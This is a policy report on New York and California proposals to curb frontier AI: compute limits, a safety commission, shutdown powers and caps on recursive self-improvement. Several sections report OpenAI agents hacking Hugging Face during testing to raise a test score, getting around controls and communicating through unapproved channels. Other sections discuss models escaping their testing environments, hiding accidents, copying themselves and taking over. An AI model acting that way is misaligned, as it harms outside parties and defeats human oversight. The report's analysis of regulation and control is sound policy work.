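A company could raise billions of dollars to build superintelligence and have no revenue, because it does not plan to sell anything until it succeeds. Under the law that takes effect in January, such a company would escape most of the duties of a large developer. RAISE 2.0's spending test would close this gap by covering the company once it had spent enough.

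The bill would then impose these duties and powers, roughly in the order in which the state would use them:

1. Every three months, a developer would report how much of its AI research it had automated, including whether its models were speeding up work on their successors. It would also report its computing resources.
2. If a model's risks or a company's ability to automate research increased significantly, the company would have 72 hours to notify the state.
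3. Risk assessments would take place every 90 days.
4. Independent examiners with a state license would check the company's safety practices and its assessments.
5. DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer used for training models and for automated research.
6. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, and in particular to restrict a model's deployment in New York.

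The quarterly reports would give the state its first regular information on recursive self-improvement. Existing law mostly requires information about models that are finished or in use, whereas these reports would show how quickly a company was handing the work of building its next model over to AI. The figures will be hard to compare between companies, because measuring automation by the share of code AI writes, the share of experiments it runs or the hours of staff time it saves can give quite different results. A rising figure from one company, measured the same way each quarter, would still be useful.

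Supporters emphasize the role of the examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators currently depend on what companies volunteer and on employees who speak up, sometimes damaging their careers. He said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. State licensing would prevent developers from simply choosing the friendliest firm, but it would not make examiners more skilled. New York would still have to find enough people who understood frontier models and did not work for the companies that build them.

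### How close the computing limit comes to a ban

DIGIT's authority over computing is the strongest stop power in any of the three New York texts. StateScoop reports that the office could use it "when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks", while BKReader describes the trigger more loosely, as "when serious risks arise". The difference could decide a case, because if a limit has to be necessary, a developer can argue in court that better security or closer monitoring would have been enough. The office could act much earlier if it only had to show a serious risk.

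Either version falls well short of a prohibition, because nothing happens until DIGIT acts. DIGIT may never act if it is short of staff or the governor does not want a fight with the industry. Neither outlet reports that the bill mentions superintelligence, and a company could go ahead if it convinced DIGIT that its system was safe.

Limiting computing is also an indirect way to limit what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, and automated research should help them find more. DIGIT would therefore have to keep lowering the limit for it to remain effective. The office would also depend on the company's own reports of how much computing it used, and much of that computing may take place in other states.

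Still, DIGIT could use the power during training, whereas the June 2025 clause applied only when a company put a finished model to use. By then, someone could have stolen the model, or it could have escaped. DIGIT could also specifically slow automated research, which is how many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive. An official determined to stop a company from building superintelligence would have a much better chance under RAISE 2.0 than under any frontier AI law that New York or California has enacted.

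The daily penalties would help enforce such an order. A company that defied the state would owe more than the June 2025 bill's maximum penalty for a first violation on the eleventh day, and a year of violations at the higher rate would cost about $1.1 billion.

### Prospects in 2027

RAISE 2.0 cannot realistically pass this year. New York's Senate finished its regular session on June 5, 2026, and *The real estate bills Albany passed, killed or kicked down the road* (Spivack, 2026) reported that any bill it had not passed was dead until the next year. Gounardes and Wright introduced theirs almost five months later, in October. It is in the Senate Rules Committee, and because the legislature's two-year term ends in December, they will have to introduce it again in January under a new number. They probably introduced it in October to start the debate early.

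The legislature is a smaller obstacle than the governor, who is harder to predict. In 2025 the legislature passed a prohibition on deploying dangerous models. That was before AI agents had broken into another company, and public concern has grown since. Governor Hochul removed the prohibition, the injunctions and most of the fines that year. Her office said in November 2026 that she would "continue exploring ways to build on the RAISE Act", which commits her to very little.

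Most likely, only part of the proposal will become law. Quarterly reports and outside examiners extend what the state already does, and Illinois's governor has signed a law with mandatory audits. The power to limit computing is new, and companies will fight it hardest. If the talks go as they did in 2025, negotiators will cut that power first.

The first RAISE Act's effective date was about 18 months after the legislature's vote. At that pace, a bill passed in June 2027 would not take effect until around the beginning of 2029.

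### The testing center at Binghamton

New York has begun to build some of the expertise that a stronger law would need. On November 10, 2026, Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. The center will independently test frontier systems, carry out research and train AI safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, put its size at more than 80 scientists.

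CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) called the center the first of its kind in the country. Its researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, and can produce dangerous results. They will use computers from Empire AI, the state's shared computing program for researchers, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

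Any ban on superintelligence would face the problem of proving to a court what a system can do, and the center could help with this. California's officials had to rely on OpenAI and the researchers it let in for information about the Hugging Face incident. A public laboratory could run its own tests and send its own experts to testify. It could also train people to become licensed examiners if RAISE 2.0 passes.

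For now, the center's access to the most important models is doubtful. The RAISE Act requires large developers to say how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to give any outsider access. Scientists at Binghamton can test models on the market, but they have no right under the Act to examine unreleased models or training runs in progress. A state would need to examine both to stop a superintelligence before it existed.

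## The California ballot initiative for an AI safety commission

California and New York both dropped the strictest provisions from their AI bills as governors and companies negotiated over them. California voters can bypass such negotiations by passing a law themselves. In December 2025, Alexander Oldham, a private citizen from the San Francisco Bay Area, filed initiative 25-0034, which would have created a state commission with the power to delay advances in AI. He withdrew it in February 2026. The initiative went well beyond requiring disclosure, though it would not have banned superintelligence. Anyone who writes a stricter measure for 2028 will face many of the same choices.

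### The commission and the companies it would cover

The full text, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), provides for a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The governor would appoint three members, the attorney general two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly one each. For five years after leaving, members could not work for a company they had regulated.

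The commission would regulate any company that met three tests. First, the company would need to have its main AI research site in California or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. Second, it would need to meet at least two of six measures of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, or more than 500 AI staff worldwide. Third, it would need to control an AI system above a capability threshold. Revenue is only one of the six measures of size, so the commission, like RAISE Act 2.0, could regulate a company that had no product to sell yet.

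The commission would set the capability threshold by regulation and review it at least once a year. Until it set one, a system would qualify if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it could work on a complex task for over 48 hours without human help, or if it could pass licensing exams in three of five professions (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis). The measure never uses the word "superintelligence", and its interim threshold was far below that level, since frontier models could already pass several of these exams when Oldham filed it.

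### Notice, delay and emergency orders

Each company would publish a protection plan explaining how it dealt with five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would certify companies whose plans matched the industry's best practices, meaning practices that at least one frontier company already used successfully.

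Companies would have to notify the commission before any "capability expansion". Under the initial criteria, this included training a system with 50 percent more computing power than the company's previous best, letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check, and enabling any recursive self-improvement.

A certified company would give 14 days' notice and then go ahead unless the commission issued an emergency order. Other companies would give 45 days' notice, during which the commission could assess the risks and object. The commission could then order a delay of up to 180 days, so a company might wait about seven and a half months. The company could end the delay by fixing the problem, and it could proceed if the commission missed a deadline.

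The commission could order a delay only if it found that a company's plan was materially inadequate, that a certified competitor had proved better practices feasible, that the gap created a material risk, and that a delay was necessary to keep the company from getting ahead of safer competitors. It could never delay every frontier company at once.

These rules would give companies a reason to compete on safety, since the careful ones could move faster. But the rules would not help against a danger that every company handled badly. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no competitor has a better practice, so the commission could not delay anyone.

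One clause might have let the commission get around the rule against delaying the whole industry, which mentions only delay orders. The clause allowed the commission to create a class of high-risk expansions that needed its approval in advance. The commission could have put recursive self-improvement in that class and then approved no requests. A company would have replied that the measure lets the commission "approve, condition, or delay" expansions but does not mention refusing them, and that it forbids the commission to block them through unreasonable conditions. The company would probably have had the better argument. A summary in Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* does mention a power to deny expansions, but it seems to describe the December draft, which Oldham amended on January 5, 2026.

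Emergency orders could apply to any company, certified or not. The commission would need substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe, an imminent loss of human control, or a system actively getting around required safety controls. An order would take effect immediately and expire after 14 days, unless the commission held a hearing and extended it for up to 60 more. The Hugging Face hack might have justified such an order. The maximum of 74 days would be long enough to investigate an accident like that one, but too short for a ban on superintelligence, which has to last as long as the danger does.

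The commission's reach outside California was also limited. It could regulate staff in California who trained a model on machines elsewhere. But it could require changes to the training as a condition of approval only if the training took place in California on California infrastructure, or used Californians' data illegally. A company could avoid those conditions by renting computers in another state.

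### Penalties and costs

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Expanding capabilities despite a delay or emergency order | 20% of California revenue during the violation |
| Materially violating the protection plan or the terms of certification | 15% of California revenue during the violation |
| Materially misleading the commission | 10% of California revenue |
| Failing to file a required report | $50,000 a day |
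| Other violations by a company | $50 million |
| An executive knowingly authorizing a violation or failing to prevent one | $1 million per violation, plus pay received during it |

The measure also created felonies punishable by two to six years in prison. They applied to anyone who willfully defied an emergency order and so created a substantial risk of catastrophe, lied to the commission about a system's capabilities or safety mechanisms, or destroyed evidence the commission had told them to keep. Defying an ordinary delay order was not a felony.

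A company with $2 billion a year in California revenue that ignored a delay order for the full 180 days would have owed up to about $197 million. That is far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but a company racing to build superintelligence might still consider it worth paying. Because the fine was 20 percent of revenue, a company with no revenue would have owed nothing. The threat to executives was more serious for such a company, as was a clause that let residents, employees and public-interest groups ask a court for an injunction.

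The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties paid by the companies would generally cover. The larger financial risk was to tax revenue. The office warned that companies might change their research, development or investment decisions in response to the measure, though it called this uncertain.

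A ban on superintelligence would give companies a much stronger reason to leave, and California can hardly ignore the cost. Walters (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that the politicians trying to get tougher on AI also depend on proceeds from AI stocks to support the state budget. Oldham's measure would have required a company to give 90 days' notice before moving its main AI research out of the state. The commission could then have set conditions on the move, although the company would certainly have challenged them in court.

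### Why voters never considered it

Oldham had worked for his family's small boat-chartering business and had no experience of political campaigns. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which draws on his interview with Politico, he wrote this measure and a second one himself, with legal help from chatbots. He said he had never intended a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness.

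The state cleared Oldham to start collecting signatures on February 4, 2026. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), he had 180 days to collect them from 546,651 registered voters. The deadline was August 3, but the state had to finish verifying signatures by June 25 for the measure to appear on the November ballot, and it suggested submitting them by April 17. To meet the April date, Oldham would have needed about 7,600 valid signatures a day. No signature drive is known to have begun.

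OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, its main rival. OpenAI asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign watchdog, to investigate his ties to the technology industry. Oldham called the connection a coincidence and said he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years. Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had nothing to do with them.

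Oldham withdrew both measures on February 24, according to SFist, or February 26, according to Ballotpedia. He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". A company may legitimately ask who is behind a ballot measure, but few people without money or lawyers would want to face such an inquiry. A campaign with professional staff would cope better. Even without OpenAI's complaint, this measure would have had almost no chance of reaching the ballot, because Oldham had no organization to collect the signatures.

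Other AI proposals for 2026 also failed to reach voters. Ballotpedia (2025) counted five AI initiatives filed by mid-December 2025. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) lists 14 propositions for the November election, and none is about AI.

### A ballot measure in 2028

Californians could next vote on an AI initiative at a general election in November 2028. An ordinary statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which will be that of November 2026. If turnout is close to that of 2022, this would again be about 550,000 signatures. A constitutional amendment needs 8 percent, which CalMatters (2026) put at 874,641 for a measure on children's use of chatbots that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed together.

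If the 2028 deadline falls in mid-April, as it did in 2026, a campaign would have to file by about August 2027. This assumes it uses the full 180 days to collect signatures and, like Oldham, waits about two months after filing for permission to start. An unrelated campaign is already ahead of that schedule. Gotta (2026), in *Effort to repeal California's top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying*, reported that the state had cleared its measure for signature gathering in July 2026.

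The average initiative campaign in California in 2024 cost nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia. At that rate, 550,000 signatures would cost about $8.3 million. A few wealthy donors could easily pay this, but persuading a majority of voters would cost extra, and the industry's political committees have far more to spend.

Companies could also put a rival measure on the ballot. OpenAI and Common Sense Media first planned competing initiatives on chatbots for children, and each provided that the one with more votes would prevail. CalMatters reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law. If a superintelligence ban looked likely to qualify, its opponents could draft a milder measure with a similar clause and present it to voters as the sensible way to make AI safe.

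If voters passed a ban, the legislature would have trouble weakening it. Under the California constitution, legislators may change an initiative statute only with voters' approval, unless the statute lets them act alone. Oldham's measure let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote in each chamber to further its purposes, but required voter approval for any change that narrowed its coverage or weakened enforcement. Opponents would therefore need another statewide vote to make cuts like those that weakened SB 53.

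The same protection would make mistakes harder to fix. If a ban defined superintelligence too narrowly, supporters might need another election to change it, unless the measure let legislators strengthen the ban or let a commission update the definition. Winning a popular vote also would not protect the ban from federal preemption.

An initiative can be useful even if it never reaches the ballot, because its supporters can offer to withdraw it in return for a law. LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026) describes Democratic leaders making such deals with interest groups shortly before the June deadline. A campaign with enough signatures for a ban could use them to push for weaker but still binding measures, such as the shutdown powers in Newsom's 2026 plan.

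New York has no initiative process, so supporters of a ban there cannot use this kind of leverage. Citizens can propose statutes in 21 states, according to Ballotpedia.

### Data center votes and support for a ban

On November 3, 2026, the side opposed to data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, names five Ohio communities where restrictions passed with around 70 percent of the vote or more.

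*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) lists ten states with such votes, including California but not New York. In June, early results had already pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centers in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that it would be the state's first.

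These results show that voters will ban something the AI industry wants, even when the industry spends heavily in the same election. Ruddock reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent millions on races around the country with little success. The results are much weaker evidence of how people would vote on superintelligence, because most of the reasons they gave were local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Building a data center in the next county instead would satisfy a resident who wants lower bills and less noise, but not one who fears superintelligence.

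National polling supports this distinction. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 63 percent of voters did not want an AI data center nearby and 13 percent supported one. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29 percent supported one. Yet about 55 percent of the same group wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause. MAGA supporters are a minority in California, so a ban could pass there without them. But their answers show that someone can vote against a data center and still want AI development to continue.

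Polls also differ on how much the subject mattered in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in the network's exit polls. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek panel that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent. The most likely explanation is that people can call many issues major but name only one as their main reason. People vote directly on the subject of a ballot measure, so a ban could pass even if few voters considered AI their top concern.

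Some evidence points to a broader wish for control over AI. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, argued that general anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centers. But people who want a crackdown on drug companies do not usually want to ban drug development, and the same may be true of AI.

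A poll of Californians on a ban itself would be much better evidence than votes against data centers, especially if pollsters told respondents that companies might leave and that other states could go on building the technology. Voters who turned down a data center mostly gave up a project they did not want nearby, whereas Californians would be risking jobs and tax revenue they already have if they passed a statewide ban.

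## California's 2026 plan for shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI

California's legislature could act well before voters get another chance in 2028. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends giving the state authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. The cap comes closest to a ban on superintelligence because many researchers expect recursive self-improvement to be the fastest route to it. The recommendations won't bind companies unless the legislature turns them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

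### The hack and the September order

The plan grew out of the accident in June and July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot". Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that agents could now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were far from superintelligent, and people could investigate afterward. But the accident worries supporters of a ban because the agents attacked another company to get a better score on a test, without anyone telling them to.

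*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Newsom had responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order notes that agents had hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed, and that people had apparently tried to use AI products to create biological weapons.

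A governor can give orders to state agencies, but new duties for private companies generally require a statute. The order therefore asked for advice and, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation, new safety regulations* noted, did not itself require a shutoff. It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to consult national experts on whether California should:

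- make large frontier developers host outside verifiers in their labs for periodic audits
- have outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover losses of control like the recent ones

The third item brought back an idea from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). None of the four items mentions recursive self-improvement, but the order told the agency to cover "at least" these subjects, so the agency and its advisers were able to add the cap.

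### SB 813 and AB 1405

The order also set deadlines for carrying out two laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organizations with the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

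Neither law prohibits companies from building anything. SB 813 provides for qualified inspectors, but frontier developers do not yet have to let them inspect.

The agency has until May 1, 2027, to post the criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027, to start running the auditor registry. Organizations will then have to apply, hire staff and gain access to the labs, so California is unlikely to have many certified inspectors at work before the end of 2027. A cap on self-improvement would be hard to enforce without them, because only someone with access to a company's internal records can tell whether its computers are serving customers or designing the next model.

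### What the report recommends

The Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies new legal designs for AI; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies how to govern new technology. Reich said a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than the models the company designs, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

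*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, is the fullest account of the recommendations apart from the governor's summary. The table compares the main recommendations with existing law.

| | California law at the end of 2026 | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum |
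| Outside testing | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| Reports of imminent catastrophic risks | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No requirement | Developer must show it can shut models down, and the state can order it to |
| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | Developer must disclose the computing it uses to automate AI development, and the state can impose a cap |

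**Baseline standards.** According to Ziosi, SB 53 lets frontier companies design their own risk management. Under the plan, the state would set standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. The governor's summary applies them to "all AI companies", though a bill would presumably require less of a startup that sells chatbots to restaurants than of OpenAI.

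These standards could be as restrictive as the cap. If the state required developers to show that people could reliably keep control of a model, the standard would prohibit a superintelligence until somebody could show this for one. But a standard that only required companies to have a written plan for keeping control would not prohibit any model.

**Independent testing.** Outsiders would test models throughout training, not only before release. Early testing matters because a system might be dangerous while still inside the lab, as the agents in the Hugging Face hack were. The state would license the testers and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or skill.

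Auditors' independence from the labs is already a problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. The report suggests that legislators consider having the state assign evaluators, but leaves them to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators, which may affect how many hard questions the evaluators ask.

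**Incident reports.** The plan would cut the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, a day shorter than New York's. It would also expand what companies have to report. For accidents like the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI did not have to report, this matters more than the shorter deadline. The plan would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, partly reversing one of the late cuts to SB 53.

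**Emergency shutdown.** A developer would have to plan how to contain a dangerous model, have outsiders verify the plan, and show that it could shut the model down. The state could order a shutdown if the developer refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Newsweek reports that California's plan calls for several layers of intervention rather than a single off switch. This is sensible because an agent may be running on thousands of machines, and cutting its internet access could stop an attack faster than shutting them all down.

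The shutdown power would work best when an accident is visible and the company refuses to shut its model down. It would be of little use if nobody had noticed the accident, or if copies of the model had already left the developer's control. A superintelligence might be able to hide an accident and copy itself elsewhere, so the state would need to be able to stop a training run before the model could do either. Legislators should say plainly whether "shutdown" includes stopping a training run.

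### The cap on self-improvement

The governor recommends the cap to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, but the list of recommendations doesn't specify a number, a trigger or an official to impose it. Legislators will have to settle these points, and their choices will determine whether the cap slows anyone down.

Before California limits self-improving AI, it will need a better definition of recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes it as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor "without human input". If a limit covered only that, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each experiment, even if the employee barely understood what the model was doing.

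Developers are already partway to self-improving AI. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that disclosures two leading labs made in the same week showed AI doing more and more of the work on its next version. Under a strict reading of California's definition, none of that work would count as self-improvement as long as people supervised it, even loosely.

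A cap on any use of AI in AI research would be too broad, because it would cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a typo. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to tell routine development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A bill could base this distinction on features an inspector can check, such as whether people choose the experiments and whether a model's changes go into its successor before anyone reviews them.

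Computing power is the natural thing to cap, since the report would have developers disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development. Inspectors would need detailed records, because developers can use the same machines to answer customers' questions in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offers a more developed version of this idea. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing among uses such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The proposal would cap the last of these uses at 15 percent of a company's computing. The company in the paper's example starts at 64 percent, so it would have to cut that share by more than three quarters.

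With a cap on a share, regulators don't have to guess how much computing is dangerous, but the permitted amount grows with the company. If the company in the example expanded to a little over four times its original computing capacity, 15 percent of the new total would be as much computing as the 64 percent it used before. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this but, like New York's proposed limit, would need regular revision.

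Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid runaway improvement in AI, by about a year if it began in January 2027. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable. California could not meet their start date, and a state cap would not cover everyone.

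Another option is to make companies wait before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic will wait 14 days, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period is easy to check, since it needs only two dates. It also limits how many times a year a model can help build its successor. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. A waiting period would not limit how much a model improved in each round, and a company could try to avoid it by calling a new model an update of the old one.

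Someone must also decide when to impose the cap. The Government Operations Agency would know the verifiers and the Office of Emergency Services would have the incident reports, but the governor appoints the heads of both. A governor who feared losing the industry could leave the power unused. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to pressure but would take longer to set up.

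The trigger for the cap could be a finding that a company's research had become too risky, or a fixed measurement, such as the amount of computing its research agents used. A finding would let officials respond to unforeseen dangers, but they would have to prove, against a company with better information, that a catastrophe was likely. A fixed measurement would not require that proof, so legislators would do better to include one if they wanted the cap to apply before an accident.

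### How a power to cap differs from a ban

The governor's office calls this part of the plan an authority to cap recursive self-improvement, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, responded to the report by writing that the state was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT". An authority to cap is a form of stop power, so a company could continue until an official set a limit, and then argue in court that the official had too little evidence or had set the limit too low. The official could later raise the limit without a vote in the legislature.

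Bullock's description would be right if legislators set the cap at zero in the statute. Even then, the law would ban only a method of developing superintelligence. A company could still try to build one with human researchers and more computing power, and would not violate the cap if it succeeded. This approach might take much longer, which is the main reason to support a cap.

A judge could enforce the cap using only records of how a company used its computers, without proof that an unfinished system will be a superintelligence. RAISE Act 2.0 would give New York a similar power over computing, so a company could eventually face limits in both states.

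### Reactions to the plan

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects enthusiastic statements from safety groups. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thinks Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if the plan becomes law. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, said the verifiers' first priority should be monitoring steps toward self-improvement. It also welcomed the report's proposal to treat a company as a large developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue, much as RAISE Act 2.0 would.

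Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised the proposed power to order corrective action, which would let the state require a fix where a shutdown would be excessive. Bullock had expected the "kill switch" to be silly but found the section on it useful. He also liked the proposals on incident reports, but cautioned that much would depend on the wording of the eventual bill.

The governor's office selected these statements, so they are poor evidence of how much opposition the plan will meet.

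The developer Anthropic gave a friendly but limited response. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance discussion of issues like independent evaluation. Amodei's essay, published less than two weeks later, shows that Anthropic would accept some legal limit on self-improvement. A fixed wait would be easier for a company to plan around than a cap that an official could tighten at any time. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a law, because its voluntary wait gives competitors an advantage that a legally required one would remove.

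Some critics think a shutdown power is not enough. *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a CalMatters guest commentary written before the report, made that argument in its title. The report's recommendations seem consistent with that view, since most of them concern what happens before an emergency. Andrew Freedman, who supports the plan, expects arguments over cost, timing and whether the states or the federal government should be responsible. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum.

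### Becerra and the 2027 legislature

Becerra responded on the day of the release by promising to start in January. He said that California had the first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He said he would work with the legislature to enact robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

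His list leaves out the cap on self-improvement. He has not ruled one out, since he said he would "calibrate further" where the evidence called for it. But the incoming governor praised the report and promised four of its main ideas, so he probably considered the fifth and chose to omit it. The cap would also cost the companies the most, which makes it the easiest to give up in negotiations.

No bill to carry out the plan exists yet, because legislators cannot introduce bills for the new session until December 7. Who will sponsor one is unclear. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan are obvious candidates, since the plan builds on their laws, and Bauer-Kahan has questioned state officials about the Hugging Face hack. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has been running for Congress.

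Under the California constitution, legislators must normally wait about a month before acting on a new bill, so hearings could begin soon after Becerra takes office. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill takes effect immediately but needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 53 won 57 and 29 on its final votes, so a two-thirds majority for an AI safety law is possible, but the legislature had by then removed most of the provisions that companies disliked.

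AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. A special session would have let Newsom, who has an interest in the plan's success, lead the negotiations. He presented the plan during a visit to Washington, and CalMatters says he will probably run for president. He can campaign on the plan whether or not it becomes law, but Becerra will have to deal with the companies' response.

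### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in the week that Newsom released the report, without waiting for new powers. According to Newsweek, his central claim is that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. CalMatters describes the suit as an attempt to hold OpenAI legally responsible for attacks its agents carried out.

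The claim has two parts, which could lead to different results. To prove that OpenAI misled people, Bonta would compare what the company said about its safeguards with what it did. If he won on that alone, OpenAI could comply by making more modest claims about its safety. To prove that OpenAI endangered the public, he would have to examine the testing itself, and if he succeeded, a judge could order the company to change how it works.

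California's attorney general usually brings cases about misleading business conduct under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. If a judge found that a company had misled a million Californians, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, though judges have wide discretion to set a lower amount. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

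The same law allows injunctions, and Bonta might not have to wait for a trial to get one. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court made it easier for governments to get an early injunction under a law that provides for one. If the government shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant proves that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

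A judge almost certainly could not use this power to stop OpenAI from developing more capable AI in general, because an injunction has to address the unlawful conduct, and no California law makes it unlawful to build a powerful model. A judge could more plausibly forbid OpenAI from testing its agents' hacking skills on systems connected to the internet, or require better monitoring before such tests resumed. Such an order might delay a particular model by weeks or months, but it would bind only OpenAI.

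A settlement might achieve more than a judgment, because OpenAI could agree to measures that a judge might lack the power to order, such as admitting outside evaluators or keeping an emergency shutdown system. In negotiations, Bonta would find it useful that OpenAI has described the accident as evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards". OpenAI can reply that it published this account voluntarily, and that companies will disclose less after the next accident if the state punishes candor. The plan's reporting rules would weaken that argument by making disclosure mandatory.

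### What California stands to lose

The columnist Dan Walters has pointed out that the state budget depends partly on the industry these powers would restrict. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California.

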